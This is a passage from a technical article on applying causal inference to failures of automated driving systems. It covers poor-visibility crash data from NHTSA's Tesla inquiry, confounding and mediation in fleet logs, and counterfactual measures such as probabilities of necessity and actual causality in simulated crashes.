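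| Crashes per million km of "reduced visibility" | 50 | 50 |

The update prevents half of the crashes, but the rate under NHTSA's definition stays the same. An engineer who wants to estimate the effect of fog has to define fog without reference to the detector, for example by how far a person can see or by the visibility a roadside instrument measures. Trouble with classification then mediates the effect of fog on crashes.

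NHTSA also asks in the letter for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the severity of each condition where Tesla knows it. These measurements avoid the difficulty above because they describe the first part of the causal path and do not depend on any crash. If FSD detected a stationary car at 150 metres in clear air and at 60 metres in fog (hypothetical figures), the braking required to stop in time from 100 km/h would rise from 2.6 to 6.4 m/s². The number of crashes would still depend on how often such encounters occur and on what the drivers do.

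### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA learned of most of the nine crashes through its Standing General Order or media reports. The agency issued the order in June 2021 and revised it in 2025. It requires certain manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with an ADS or SAE level 2 driver assistance (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). Espeland, who works at NHTSA, presents her counts of these crashes as descriptive statistics and makes no claims about safety from them.

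That caution is justified because a crash count lacks the denominator needed to calculate a crash rate. Comparing rates in good and poor visibility requires four numbers, and the July letter includes a direct request for only one.

| | Poor visibility | Good visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with FSD engaged | Requested, with the class of road | Not requested |
| Distance driven with FSD engaged | Only as part of a total | Only as part of a total |

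Crash reports under the order can partly fill the top right cell. For the bottom row, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility or class of road. The mileage figures begin in July 2024, so they leave out the month of the fatal crash.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If Tesla were more likely to miss glare crashes than others, perhaps because its software did not register the glare, the reports would understate the effect of glare.

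Outside researchers have even less information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal crashes, and redactions also limited what the public could learn about them. Without a description of the crash, an analyst may be unable to tell whether glare or fog was present.

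### Estimating risk without counting every kilometre

Suppose a fleet's file contains 100 crashes, 30 of them in fog. These counts are compatible with very different effects of fog on crash risk, depending on how much of the driving took place in fog.

| Share of all driving in fog | Crash rate in fog relative to other weather |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 times as high |
| 30% | Equal |
| 50% | 0.43 times as high |

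The first ratio is (30/5) / (70/95) ≈ 8.1. Selecting only crashes is an extreme form of the selection problem in the dusk example, where the fleet stored only drives with a takeover. The outcome still varied in those recordings, because some of the drives had no miss, but every record in a file of crashes has the same outcome.

To fill the gap, the operator can draw 1,000 kilometres at random from its driving logs and check the weather for each, instead of classifying every kilometre. If 50 of them were in fog, the odds of fog are 50 to 950 in ordinary driving and 30 to 70 among crashes. The ratio of these odds is again about 8.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14. Epidemiologists call this design a case-control study. Sampling ordinary driving makes it possible to estimate the crash ratio but does not remove confounding, so the operator should also record the road,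 the hour and the other variables in its adjustment set.

### Automated and human-driven crashes at dusk

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compares two groups of crashes, drawn from 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance systems and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. A matched design compares each crash in one group with crashes in the other that share chosen features, so differences in those features cannot distort the result.

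Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that crashes of vehicles with an ADS are generally less likely than human-driven crashes in similar scenarios, with two exceptions. They report a figure 5.25 times as high for the automated vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns. The first figure is not necessarily strong evidence that low light is a triggering condition, because in a study of this design such a figure is an odds ratio, which can have two sources.

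The number of crashes in any group equals its crash rate *r* multiplied by the distance driven *K*. With A for automated and H for human-driven vehicles, the odds that a crash at dusk involves an automated vehicle are

(*r*_A,dusk × *K*_A,dusk) / (*r*_H,dusk × *K*_H,dusk).

Dividing these odds by the same expression for daytime and collecting the rates and distances gives

odds ratio = [(*r*_A,dusk / *r*_H,dusk) / (*r*_A,day / *r*_H,day)] × [(*K*_A,dusk / *K*_H,dusk) / (*K*_A,day / *K*_H,day)].

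The first bracket is the relative risk, which shows how much worse automated vehicles do compared with human drivers at dusk than by day. The second is the relative exposure, which shows whether automated vehicles do a larger share of their driving at dusk than humans do. Crash records alone determine only the product of the two.

If both groups split their driving between dusk and day in the same proportions, the relative exposure is 1 and the whole factor of 5.25 is due to risk. But if, for every 80 km by day, humans drive 4 km at dawn or dusk and test fleets drive 21 km, perhaps because their engineers want recordings in difficult light, the relative exposure is 21/4 = 5.25. The relative risk is then 1, and dusk poses no special problem for the automated vehicles. A smaller difference in schedules, giving a relative exposure of 2, would leave a relative risk of about 2.6.

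Matching removes differences only in the features used for the match. Matching crashes on road type, for instance, removes differences in how much the two groups use each type of road, but the automated vehicles may still drive more at dusk on each type. An analyst cannot match on lighting and also estimate its effect. The general conclusion that automated vehicles crash less often has the same weakness, because every vehicle in the data had crashed.

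Differences in reporting are a third factor. An operator under a legal duty may report minor contacts that two human drivers would settle between themselves. This underreporting of human-driven crashes does not affect the odds ratio if it is equally common at dusk and by day. If the file contains all automated crashes but only 30 per cent of human-driven crashes at dusk and 50 per cent by day, the odds ratio is too high by a factor of 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7.

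Even with perfect mileage data, the relative risk would not measure the causal effect of dusk on automated vehicles. Suppose that dusk raises the human crash rate from 2 to 4 per million km and the automated rate from 1 to 2. Dusk doubles both rates, so the relative risk is 1 despite the effect on automated vehicles. To estimate that effect, the analyst needs the automated vehicles' own crashes and kilometres in both light conditions. Human drivers are a useful benchmark for the separate question of which vehicle is safer at dusk.

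### A log in which fog looks safe

An operator with complete records of crashes, distance and weather still has to decide which variables to adjust for. In the following invented log, fog triples the crash rate on both types of road.

| Type of road | Crashes per million km, clear | Crashes per million km, fog | Share of clear driving | Share of fog driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 | 30 | 80% | 10% |
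| Quiet | 1 | 3 | 20% | 90% |

The overall rates are

- clear: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 crashes per million km
- fog: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 crashes per million km

The fleet therefore has fewer crashes per kilometre in fog, a reversal like the one in the luminance example. The weather was clearly a confounder in that example, but the role of the road is less obvious here because an operator can choose where to drive.

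Suppose quiet roads are simply foggier, perhaps because they run through river valleys, and the operator uses the same routes in all weather. Location then affects both the fog and the crash rate:

- type of road → fog → crash
- type of road → crash

Road type is a confounder, and the adjustment formula applies. If a tenth of driving is in fog, busy roads make up 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 per cent of all driving. The adjusted rates are 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 1 = 7.57 crashes per million km in clear weather and 0.73 × 30 + 0.27 × 3 = 22.71 in fog, so fog triples the crash rate.

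Now suppose that fog is equally common everywhere, but the operator moves its vehicles to quiet roads when it appears. The arrow between fog and road then points the other way:

- fog → type of road → crash
- fog → crash

The type of road is a mediator, and the total effect of fog is the plain difference between the two crash rates. Fog lowers the rate from 8.2 to 5.7 crashes per million km because the operator responds to it. Without that response, the vehicles would still drive 80 per cent of their distance on busy roads in fog, and the rate would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 3 = 24.6. The policy thus prevents 18.9 crashes per million km driven in fog. The software performs just as badly in fog as it did in the first case.

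Both accounts fit the log exactly, and a larger log would not show which is correct. The operator can find out by checking its dispatch rules, or by comparing the routes it planned before the fog appeared with the routes its vehicles drove.

### When both explanations are true

The planned routes become essential if quiet roads are foggier *and* the operator avoids busy roads in fog. Suppose busy roads make up 80 per cent of planned driving in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog. The operator moves three quarters of the planned busy-road driving in fog to quiet roads, which leaves the 10 per cent in the log. For simplicity, assume each detour is as long as the original route.

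The planned road is a confounder, since nobody chose it in response to the fog. The road that the vehicle actually takes is a mediator. An analyst who wants the total effect adjusts for the plan and leaves the actual road alone:

| Planned road | Crashes per million km, clear | Crashes per million km, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 | 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 3 = 9.75 |
| Quiet | 1 | 3 |

When a tenth of the driving is in fog, 76 per cent of all planned driving is on busy roads. The adjusted rates are 7.84 in clear weather and 8.13 in fog, so fog has almost no total effect. The same log is therefore consistent with a reduction of 2.5 crashes per million km, almost no change, or a threefold increase, depending on why the vehicles drove where they did.

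All three comparisons also leave out journeys that the fleet no longer makes. If an operator refuses trips in fog and its passengers drive themselves instead, their crashes will not appear in its log. If it suspends service only in dense fog, its vehicles still drive in thin fog, but the log provides little evidence of how the software would perform in denser fog.

### Road choice in real fleets

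Operators do change the mix of roads, though not always because of the weather. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that Waymo suspended freeway operations after its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed. If a suspension of this kind began just before a foggy winter, most of the fleet's fog driving would be on other roads, even though nobody had changed a route because of fog. The date would be a common cause:

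- fog ← date → type of road → crash

Adjusting for road type blocks this path. But if an operator adds new software in the same months, that opens another path, so the analyst would have to record the software version too.

Companies with complete mileage data can split their crash rates by road class. In *Article 39*, a dashboard on FSD, Tesla claims, based on its own figures, that the rate of major collisions with FSD is 40 to 69 per cent lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, across all road classes. Splitting by road class removes one likely source of bias, because drivers may use FSD more on easy roads.

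Weather could still distort the comparison within a road class. Suppose that FSD and human drivers both crash once per million km in clear weather and three times in fog, but drivers tend to switch FSD off in fog. If fog makes up 2 per cent of FSD driving and 10 per cent of manual driving, the overall rates are 1.04 and 1.20 crashes per million km. FSD appears 13 per cent safer even though the two have the same crash rate in each type of weather. A weather difference of this size would explain only part of the gap in Tesla's figures, which also do not show how FSD performs in fog.

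### Software updates as experiments

A software update is closer to an intervention than a change in the weather is, because the manufacturer decides which vehicles receive it and when. NHTSA asks Tesla how much each relevant change was expected to reduce crashes, how much it actually reduced them, and whether each crashed vehicle had the newer glare-handling software.

Comparing crash counts before and after a software update is often misleading. If a fleet has 12 glare crashes in winter, when the sun is low, and 6 in summer, a spring update that has no effect appears to halve the number. Comparing vehicles with and without the update in the same month and region avoids this problem. Hardware may still confound the result, since newer vehicles may have better cameras and also receive the update first.

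A manufacturer can remove these problems by releasing an update to a random half of compatible vehicles first. The difference in glare crashes per kilometre between the two halves is the causal effect of the update. This experiment does not require anyone to create glare, but it measures only the benefit of the update, not the total harm from glare.

### Rain in dashcam recordings

Dashcams record the uneventful driving that crash reports omit. Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, built a system that answers causal questions about such recordings. It divides the recordings into short windows of equal length and describes each window by its weather, time, scene type and traffic density (detected vehicles per minute). The outcome is traffic density, so the study does not estimate the effect of rain on failures, but it is a useful example of how to publish an estimate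 together with its assumptions.

The system works in the following steps:

1. The PC algorithm learns a causal graph. The researchers exclude impossible arrows, such as one from traffic to weather.
2. The program relearns the graph from 20 random resamples of the data and records how often each arrow appears.
3. A language model translates a user's question into a condition, an outcome and a set of restrictions, which the program checks against the variables in the data.
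4. The program uses the graph to select adjustment variables and estimates the effect by linear regression.
5. A "Causal Card" lists the estimate, the adjustment variables, the evidence for a direct arrow and the main caveats.

Li and Ortiz estimate that rain, compared with clear weather, lowers traffic density at urban intersections in peak hours by 0.036 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.024 to 0.047), based on 1,840 rainy and 7,681 clear windows. Density apparently runs from 0 to 1, so the estimated reduction is small.

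The card lists two adjustment variables, the time of day and the total number of objects. Rain can change how many vehicles are on the road and how many the camera detects, and vehicles count as objects. The total is therefore likely to be an effect of rain and to overlap with the outcome, so adjusting for it can hide much of rain's effect. Time of day is a more plausible confounder.

The learned graph also contains no direct arrow from weather to traffic density, although the estimated effect, −0.036, is clearly different from zero. Rain could affect traffic density through another variable, or the algorithm may have missed an arrow. Readers would not notice this discrepancy if they saw only the estimate.

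Li and Ortiz state that the recordings do not show driver intent, the condition of the road surface or the severity of the weather, and that their method treats the windows as independent. The independence assumption affects the confidence interval because successive windows from one drive show much the same street in the same rain. If every ten windows contained only as much information as one, the interval would be about three times as wide, running from −0.072 to roughly zero.

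They recommend the system for generating hypotheses and have not yet tested the cards with traffic planners. They note that near misses are harder than traffic density to derive from video. A study of triggering conditions would need to record either near misses or what the vehicle's own detector missed, along with how hard it was raining.

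## Whether one failure would have happened without the condition

A test vehicle is driving towards a low sun, and its camera software fails to detect a pedestrian at a crossing. Investigators want to know whether the software would have detected this pedestrian without the glare. This is a counterfactual question, and they cannot answer it from the average effect of glare across a fleet.

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes actual causality, which concerns particular events, from type causality, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer."

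### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's procedure for a single event needs a structural causal model and runs as follows:

1. Abduction: infer the unmodelled influences *U* from what happened.
2. Action: set the condition to its alternative value, as in any intervention.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the inferred *U*.

Suppose the software reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, and the engineer knows the equation

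confidence = 0.9 − 0.3 × glare − *U*.

Glare is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and *U* stands for everything else that makes this pedestrian hard to detect, such as a road-coloured coat. The logged detection confidence with glare is 0.3, so *U* = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. Without glare, the confidence would have been 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the software would have detected the pedestrian. If the logged confidence had been 0.1, *U* would be 0.5 and the confidence without glare only 0.4, so the software would still have missed the pedestrian.

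The result depends on the form of the equation. Suppose glare instead removes a third of the confidence:

confidence = (0.9 − *U*) × (1 − glare/3).

For an easy-to-detect pedestrian with *U* = 0, both equations give a confidence of 0.9 without glare and 0.6 with it. For the pedestrian with a logged confidence of 0.3, the second equation gives 0.45 without glare, which is still a miss. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on details such as how the noise enters the model.

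Pearl's procedure also keeps the background conditions, *U*, the same in the actual and the imagined world. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explores keeping the equations and letting the background conditions differ. In that approach, there might have been no glare because clouds covered the sun, but then the whole street would have been darker too. Investigators who want the effect of glare alone need Pearl's version.

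### Rerunning a simulation and editing a log

In a simulator, random number generators produce much of *U*, such as the pedestrian's path and the sensor noise. Each generator starts from a number called a seed. If the engineer saved the seeds, abduction needs no inference. The engineer restores the seeds, switches off the glare and runs the test again.

Each random process should have its own random number generator. Otherwise, if the vehicle brakes earlier in the run without glare, the program may draw extra random numbers for the surrounding traffic. The pedestrian's movement is then simulated with different numbers, so the pedestrian walks differently and the two runs no longer share the same *U*.

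On a real road, the vehicle passed the crossing once, in glare, and nobody can repeat that moment. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines a common attempt to get around this using driving world models, which are AI models that generate video of how a drive might continue. Developers often describe the output as counterfactual when the user specifies a different manoeuvre. However, the model receives only the new trajectory and the video up to the decision, so the method skips the step Pearl calls abduction. If a car emerged from a side street a moment later in the recording, the model has no information about that car and may leave it out.

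Zhang and colleagues used CARLA to run the same world under both manoeuvres, so they had the true outcome of the alternative manoeuvre. Direct predictions from two world models did not match it. The match improved substantially when the researchers transferred the surfaces visible in the full recording to the new camera view and had the model generate only the rest.

To estimate whether a detector would have found a pedestrian without glare, an engineer can edit the glare out of the recorded image and run the detector on the result. But where sunlight saturated the sensor, the pixels contain no information about the scene, and the pedestrian may have been in that part of the image. Neighbouring images may help, but the engineer has to guess the rest.

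An engineer can also rebuild the crossing many times in a simulator, varying details the log does not record, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Suppose 120 of 500 reconstructions reproduce the miss in glare, and in 90 of these the software detects the pedestrian when the glare is removed. The estimated probability that the software would have detected the pedestrian without glare is then 90/120 = 75 per cent. This estimate depends on which coat colours the engineer considered plausible and on how well the simulator represents glare.

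### Two models with the same miss rates

Investigators often know only the average effect. Suppose the miss probability is 0.06 under do(glare) and 0.02 under do(no glare), and nothing confounds glare and misses. In a structural causal model, *U* determines how the software would respond to each pedestrian with and without glare. This gives four possible types of encounter, and the table shows two ways to divide 100 encounters among them.

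| How the software would respond | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the pedestrian either way | 2 | 0 |
| Misses the pedestrian only in glare | 4 | 6 |
| Misses the pedestrian only without glare | 0 | 2 |
| Detects the pedestrian either way | 94 | 92 |

Both models produce six misses in glare and two without it. In model A, the software misses two pedestrians in any light because their coats are the colour of the road. In model B, the low sun makes those two stand out as dark silhouettes, but the glare hides six others.

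*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the condition, given that both occurred. PN is 2/3 in model A, where four of the six misses in glare depend on the glare, and 1 in model B, where all six do.

A causal Bayesian network contains only the two miss rates, so it fits both models. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) makes the same point about Bayesian networks in general. Even a perfect randomised experiment could not distinguish the two models, since it would only measure the miss rates of 6 and 2 per cent more precisely.

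### Bounds on the probability of necessity

The two rates do limit the possible answers. Let *a* be the share of encounters in which the software misses the pedestrian either way. The share of misses that occur only in glare is then 0.06 − *a*, so

PN = (0.06 − *a*) / 0.06.

The share *a* cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed 0.02, the total miss rate without glare. PN therefore lies between 0.04/0.06 = 2/3 and 1, and models A and B are the two extremes. With *p*₁ for the miss rate under do(glare) and *p*₀ for the rate under do(no glare), the bounds that Tian and Pearl derive for an unconfounded condition are

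max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

No method can narrow the bounds without further data or assumptions. When the condition raises the risk, the lower bound equals 1 − 1/RCE. Here the RCE is 3, so the lower bound is again 2/3.

Monotonicity is the assumption that the condition never prevents the outcome. Here it means that glare never helps the software detect a pedestrian, which rules out the third row of the table. If the software misses a pedestrian without glare, it would also miss that pedestrian with glare, so *a* = 0.02 and PN is exactly 2/3.

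The silhouettes in model B show how monotonicity can fail. A single pair of simulator runs refutes monotonicity if the software detects a pedestrian in glare but misses the same pedestrian without glare. Thousands of pairs without such a case would make the assumption plausible.

Additional causal knowledge can also tighten the bounds, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows. Suppose the log includes the colour of each pedestrian's coat:

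| Coat | Share of pedestrians | Missed in glare | Missed without glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Dark | 50% | 2% | 4% |

The average miss rates are still 6 per cent with glare and 2 per cent without. The software never misses a pedestrian in a pale coat when there is no glare, so PN is 1 if the missed pedestrian wore one. For a dark coat, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Pale coats account for five of every six misses in glare, which raises the lower bound from 2/3 to 5/6 when the coat colour is unknown. The software also misses dark coats less often in glare than without it, which refutes monotonicity.

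### When glare is confounded

Suppose a fleet's log contains 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. The software missed 8 of 100 pedestrians in glare and 18 of the other 900. The miss rate in glare is four times the rate without it, which would suggest a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 3/4, but glare may be more common on streets where pedestrians are hard to detect anyway.

The operator fits a random half of its vehicles with a lens hood that removes all glare and, for simplicity, changes nothing else. These vehicles miss 22 of every 1,000 pedestrians. About 18 of these misses come from encounters that would have had no glare in any case, so the other 4 come from encounters that the hood changed. Of the 8 misses in glare in the original log, only about 4 would therefore have happened without it. PN is at least 1/2. Tian and Pearl's general formula for this lower bound gives the same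 result:

[P(miss) − P(miss | do(no glare))] / P(glare, miss) = (0.026 − 0.022) / 0.008 = 0.5.

Combining an experiment with ordinary records can also raise the estimate of PN. In Tian and Pearl's invented court case, a drug raises the death rate in a randomised trial from only 1.4 to 1.6 per cent. On its own, this suggests that the drug caused one in eight deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 0.2 per cent of them die, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others. Deaths among non-users are therefore 1.4 per cent of all patients, which is already the full death rate expected if nobody took the drug. This means that no user would have died without the drug, so PN is 1.

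### The probability of sufficiency

Suppose the software detected a pedestrian on a street without glare. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that it would have missed the same pedestrian in glare.

Out of 100 encounters, 98 go well without glare. In model A, glare would have turned 4 of those 98 into misses, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 4/98 ≈ 4.1 per cent. In model B, it would have turned 6 into misses, so PS ≈ 6.1 per cent. Glare is therefore rarely sufficient to cause a miss, even though it was necessary for at least two thirds of the misses that occurred in it.

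Investigators of a past failure need the probability of necessity (PN). An operator whose vehicles have passed a crossing safely every morning needs the probability of sufficiency (PS) to predict how the same encounters would go in the evening sun. A high PN is a poor reason to cancel the evening service, since at least 94 per cent of the successful detections would still succeed in glare.

### When two conditions act together

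Suppose the software missed an object when there was glare and the lens was dirty. If the software fails only when both conditions are present, removing either would have prevented the miss. If either condition is enough to cause a miss, removing only one would have changed nothing, and an investigator who tested one condition at a time would conclude that neither caused the miss.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, developed a definition of actual cause for such cases. In Halpern's 2015 revision, a set of conditions is an actual cause of an outcome if

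1. the conditions and the outcome all occurred,
2. changing the conditions would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two requirements.

Researchers also use a condition's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions in the smallest cause that includes it.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
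|---|---|---|
| Would removing glare alone have prevented the miss? | Yes | No |
| Actual cause | Glare is one cause and dirt is another | Glare and dirt together |
| Responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |

Halpern's example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either alone would have started the fire, each is only part of a cause under his revised definition. Each counts as a cause under the earlier versions, because the analyst may consider the lightning without the match.

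The clause about holding other variables fixed matters when one condition acts before another that would have caused the same failure. Suppose glare makes the software switch the camera off, and a second later mud splashes over the lens. Without the glare, the mud would have blocked the camera and the software would still have missed the pedestrian. Most people would still name the glare as the cause. The glare also counts as the cause under the definition if the model includes a variable for whether mud blocks a working camera. The actual value of that variable is "no" because the camera was already off. If that value is held fixed, removing the glare prevents the miss.

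If the engineer leaves this variable out, the case looks the same as one in which either condition is enough, and the glare counts as only part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl stress that every causal claim of this kind is relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different answers. Halpern adds that he knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of actual cause is right, and can only show that it is useful.

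### Explaining simulated crashes

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. They studied the obstacles as conditions, not weather or light. They assume that nothing random happens outside the modelled environment, so a repeated run differs only in what they change.

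A sufficient explanation here is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. The car has to hit the same obstacle as in the original crash, because removing one obstacle can make it crash into another. An explanation cannot include obstacles the car never observed. In 32 crashes, the median explanation had two obstacles on tracks with six and three on tracks with fifteen.

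A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a failure but may not show how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, add necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to reproduce it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents it.

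The study covers twelve tracks in LiteRacer, a lightweight simulator, and three in the more detailed MetaDrive. Each track has 100 crashes, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The obstacle that the car hit has to stay in place, because removing it would be a trivial solution. As 19 obstacles have more than 500,000 subsets, the program takes a shortcut:

1. It removes random groups of obstacles in 50 simulation runs and estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the results.
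2. It removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes.
3. It looks for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also changes the outcome.

For every track and number of obstacles, this took fewer runs than an exhaustive search, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 300 to 66. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324.

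### From a crash to a nearby safe run

Yaacov and colleagues then used necessary explanations to turn a failing run into a similar run without the failure. The program uses a third of its simulation budget to find necessary explanations. For each remaining run, it picks one explanation at random and shifts only the obstacles in that explanation.

The researchers compared this method with two others, using budgets of 100 to 400 runs. DeCaF learns a model of the system from earlier passing and failing runs and uses it to guide the search. The random baseline perturbs the failing scene at random and returns the closest version that avoids the failure. The next table gives the share of crashes for which each method found a solution within 200 runs, averaged over the five obstacle counts.

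| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 89% | 68% | 80% |
| Straight | 80% | 36% | 44% |

The LiteRacer crashes were easier to avoid. With 400 runs, the new method and the random baseline always succeeded there, while DeCaF sometimes failed.

The new method also changed the scene less. For crashes that all three methods avoided within 400 runs, its average solution was the closest to the original scene in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. On the short, narrow sinusoidal track with 19 obstacles, its average distance from the original was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. The new method took about as long as random search, and DeCaF took longer.

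Part of this advantage may come from moving only a few obstacles, which keeps the total distance small regardless of which ones are moved. The study does not include a random search limited to one or two obstacles at a time as a baseline, which would show how much the explanations themselves contribute.

Removing an obstacle is also a crude change, because moving it slightly might have prevented the crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, replace the count of obstacles with a distance *d*, the size of the smallest change that prevents the crash, and define responsibility as 1/(1 + *d*). In their example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so each has a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. With distances, the values range from 0.36 to 0.90, which correspond to changes of about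 1.8 and 0.1. Applied to glare, this measure would assign more responsibility when slightly weaker sunlight would have prevented the miss than when only full shade would have.

### Using the answer in an accident investigation

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. For an unconfounded condition, a relative risk above 2 implies a PN above 1/2, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". A lower relative risk does not show that the condition was irrelevant to the case, because PN may still exceed 1/2. If glare raises the miss rate from 2 to 3 per cent, for example, the relative risk is only 1.5, but PN can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

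The bounds are more informative about many failures than about one. If the miss rate is 6 per cent in glare and 2 per cent without it, at least about 60 of 90 misses in glare would not have happened without the glare. That could support a recall, but the rates don't show which misses those were. To say more about one pedestrian, investigators need evidence about that encounter, such as the pedestrian's coat, the logged confidence or the raw images.

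They also have to specify the outcome. Suppose that, without glare, the software would have detected the pedestrian 12 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of 8.0 m/s², slightly more than the 7.8 m/s² available on the dry road in the friction example. With no reaction delay, the vehicle would still have hit the pedestrian, but at less than 10 km/h. In that case, glare was necessary for the missed detection and probably for any serious injury, but not for the collision.

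The imagined run becomes less certain the longer it lasts. Zhang and colleagues mention incident analysis and liability assessment as uses for counterfactual video. But they limit their study to roughly the first second after the vehicle's action changes, when other road users have little time to respond. Over five seconds, earlier braking might have prompted the pedestrian to stop or the driver behind to swerve.

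Finally, investigators should choose what to change in the model according to the decision they have to make. A finding that glare was necessary for the failure does not show that the manufacturer was at fault, since the pedestrian's crossing and the vehicle's speed may have been necessary too. The manufacturer could not control the sun, but it could have fitted a lens hood or a radar. To assess the design, investigators should keep the sunlight unchanged, add the hood or the radar to the model, and recompute the outcome.

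## What the cases assume and how to check it

Every estimate so far depends on assumptions that its own data cannot fully confirm. The next table lists the most important assumption for each case.

| Case | Source of the graph | Source of the data | Outcome | Assumption that carries most weight | Checked against real driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance and weather | Experts | Invented | Missed objects | Weather is the only common cause | No |
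| Reduced friction | Experts | None yet | Brake threat number | Nine variables remove all confounding | No estimate to check |
| Simulated junction | Experts | 900 CARLA runs | Required braking | Simulated light and rain act like real ones | No |
| Two redundant sensors | Experts | Invented | Objects missing from the fused list | The sensors share no cause outside the graph | No |
| Lidar recordings | Experts, revised with data | Real drives | Missed cars | The graph lacks no common cause, such as distance | Real data, but no test of the effects |
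| CART | Algorithm | CARLA tests | Violated requirements | The learned arrows point the right way | No, only in the simulator |
| Causal-Fuzzer | Algorithm | LGSVL tests | Violated requirements | Effects are linear, with suitable noise | No, only in the simulator |
| Automated and human crashes | None (matched design) | Crash records | Whether the crashed vehicle was automated | Both groups do the same share of their driving at dusk | Real data, but no test of the effects |
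| Dashcam recordings | Algorithm with expert restrictions | Real drives | Traffic density | Rain does not change the number of objects | Real data, but no test of the effects |
| Obstacle crashes | None (direct reruns) | Simulated tracks | Whether the crash still happens | Reruns differ only in the obstacles | No, only in the simulator |

Three of the ten cases use data from real roads. A proper check would compare the estimated effect with an experiment on real vehicles, and none of the ten cases includes one.

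Some assumptions matter mainly in particular cases, such as well-defined interventions for friction, transportability for simulated rain, faithfulness for learned graphs, and unbiased selection for crash files. Other assumptions affect nearly all the cases.

### Combinations that never occur

The adjustment formula compares encounters with and without the condition at each combination of values of the adjustment variables, so each combination has to occur both with and without the condition. Statisticians call this requirement positivity.

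Suppose an operator suspends its service whenever it snows. Its log then contains no information about how snow affects pedestrian detection. The operator can still estimate the effect of darkness, but only for weather without snow.

The problem is harder to notice if the operator later allows driving in snow by day but not at night. The following figures are invented.

| Weather | Share of encounters | Missed by day | Missed at night |
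|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| Snow | 10% | 5% | No data |

The adjusted miss rate by day is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 per cent. At night it is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × *q* = 3.6 + 0.1*q* per cent, where *q* is the unknown miss rate on snowy nights. Because *q* could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, darkness could add between 1.3 and 11.3 percentage points to the miss rate.

Statistical software will often return a single number anyway. A regression that adds separate effects of snow and darkness assumes that darkness adds 2 points in snow too, so it sets *q* to 7 per cent and reports an effect of 2.0 points. If the true value of *q* is 25 per cent because snowflakes reflect the headlights into the camera, the effect is 3.8 points. The confidence interval does not account for this error.

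Analysts can avoid this problem by counting the encounters in each cell before they estimate anything. If a cell is empty, they can restrict the result to the combinations that occur in the data, or add measurements from a test track. Empty cells are likely in data from automated vehicles because an operator's software enforces a rule against driving on snowy nights every time, whereas some human drivers would go out anyway.

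### How many runs a rare failure needs

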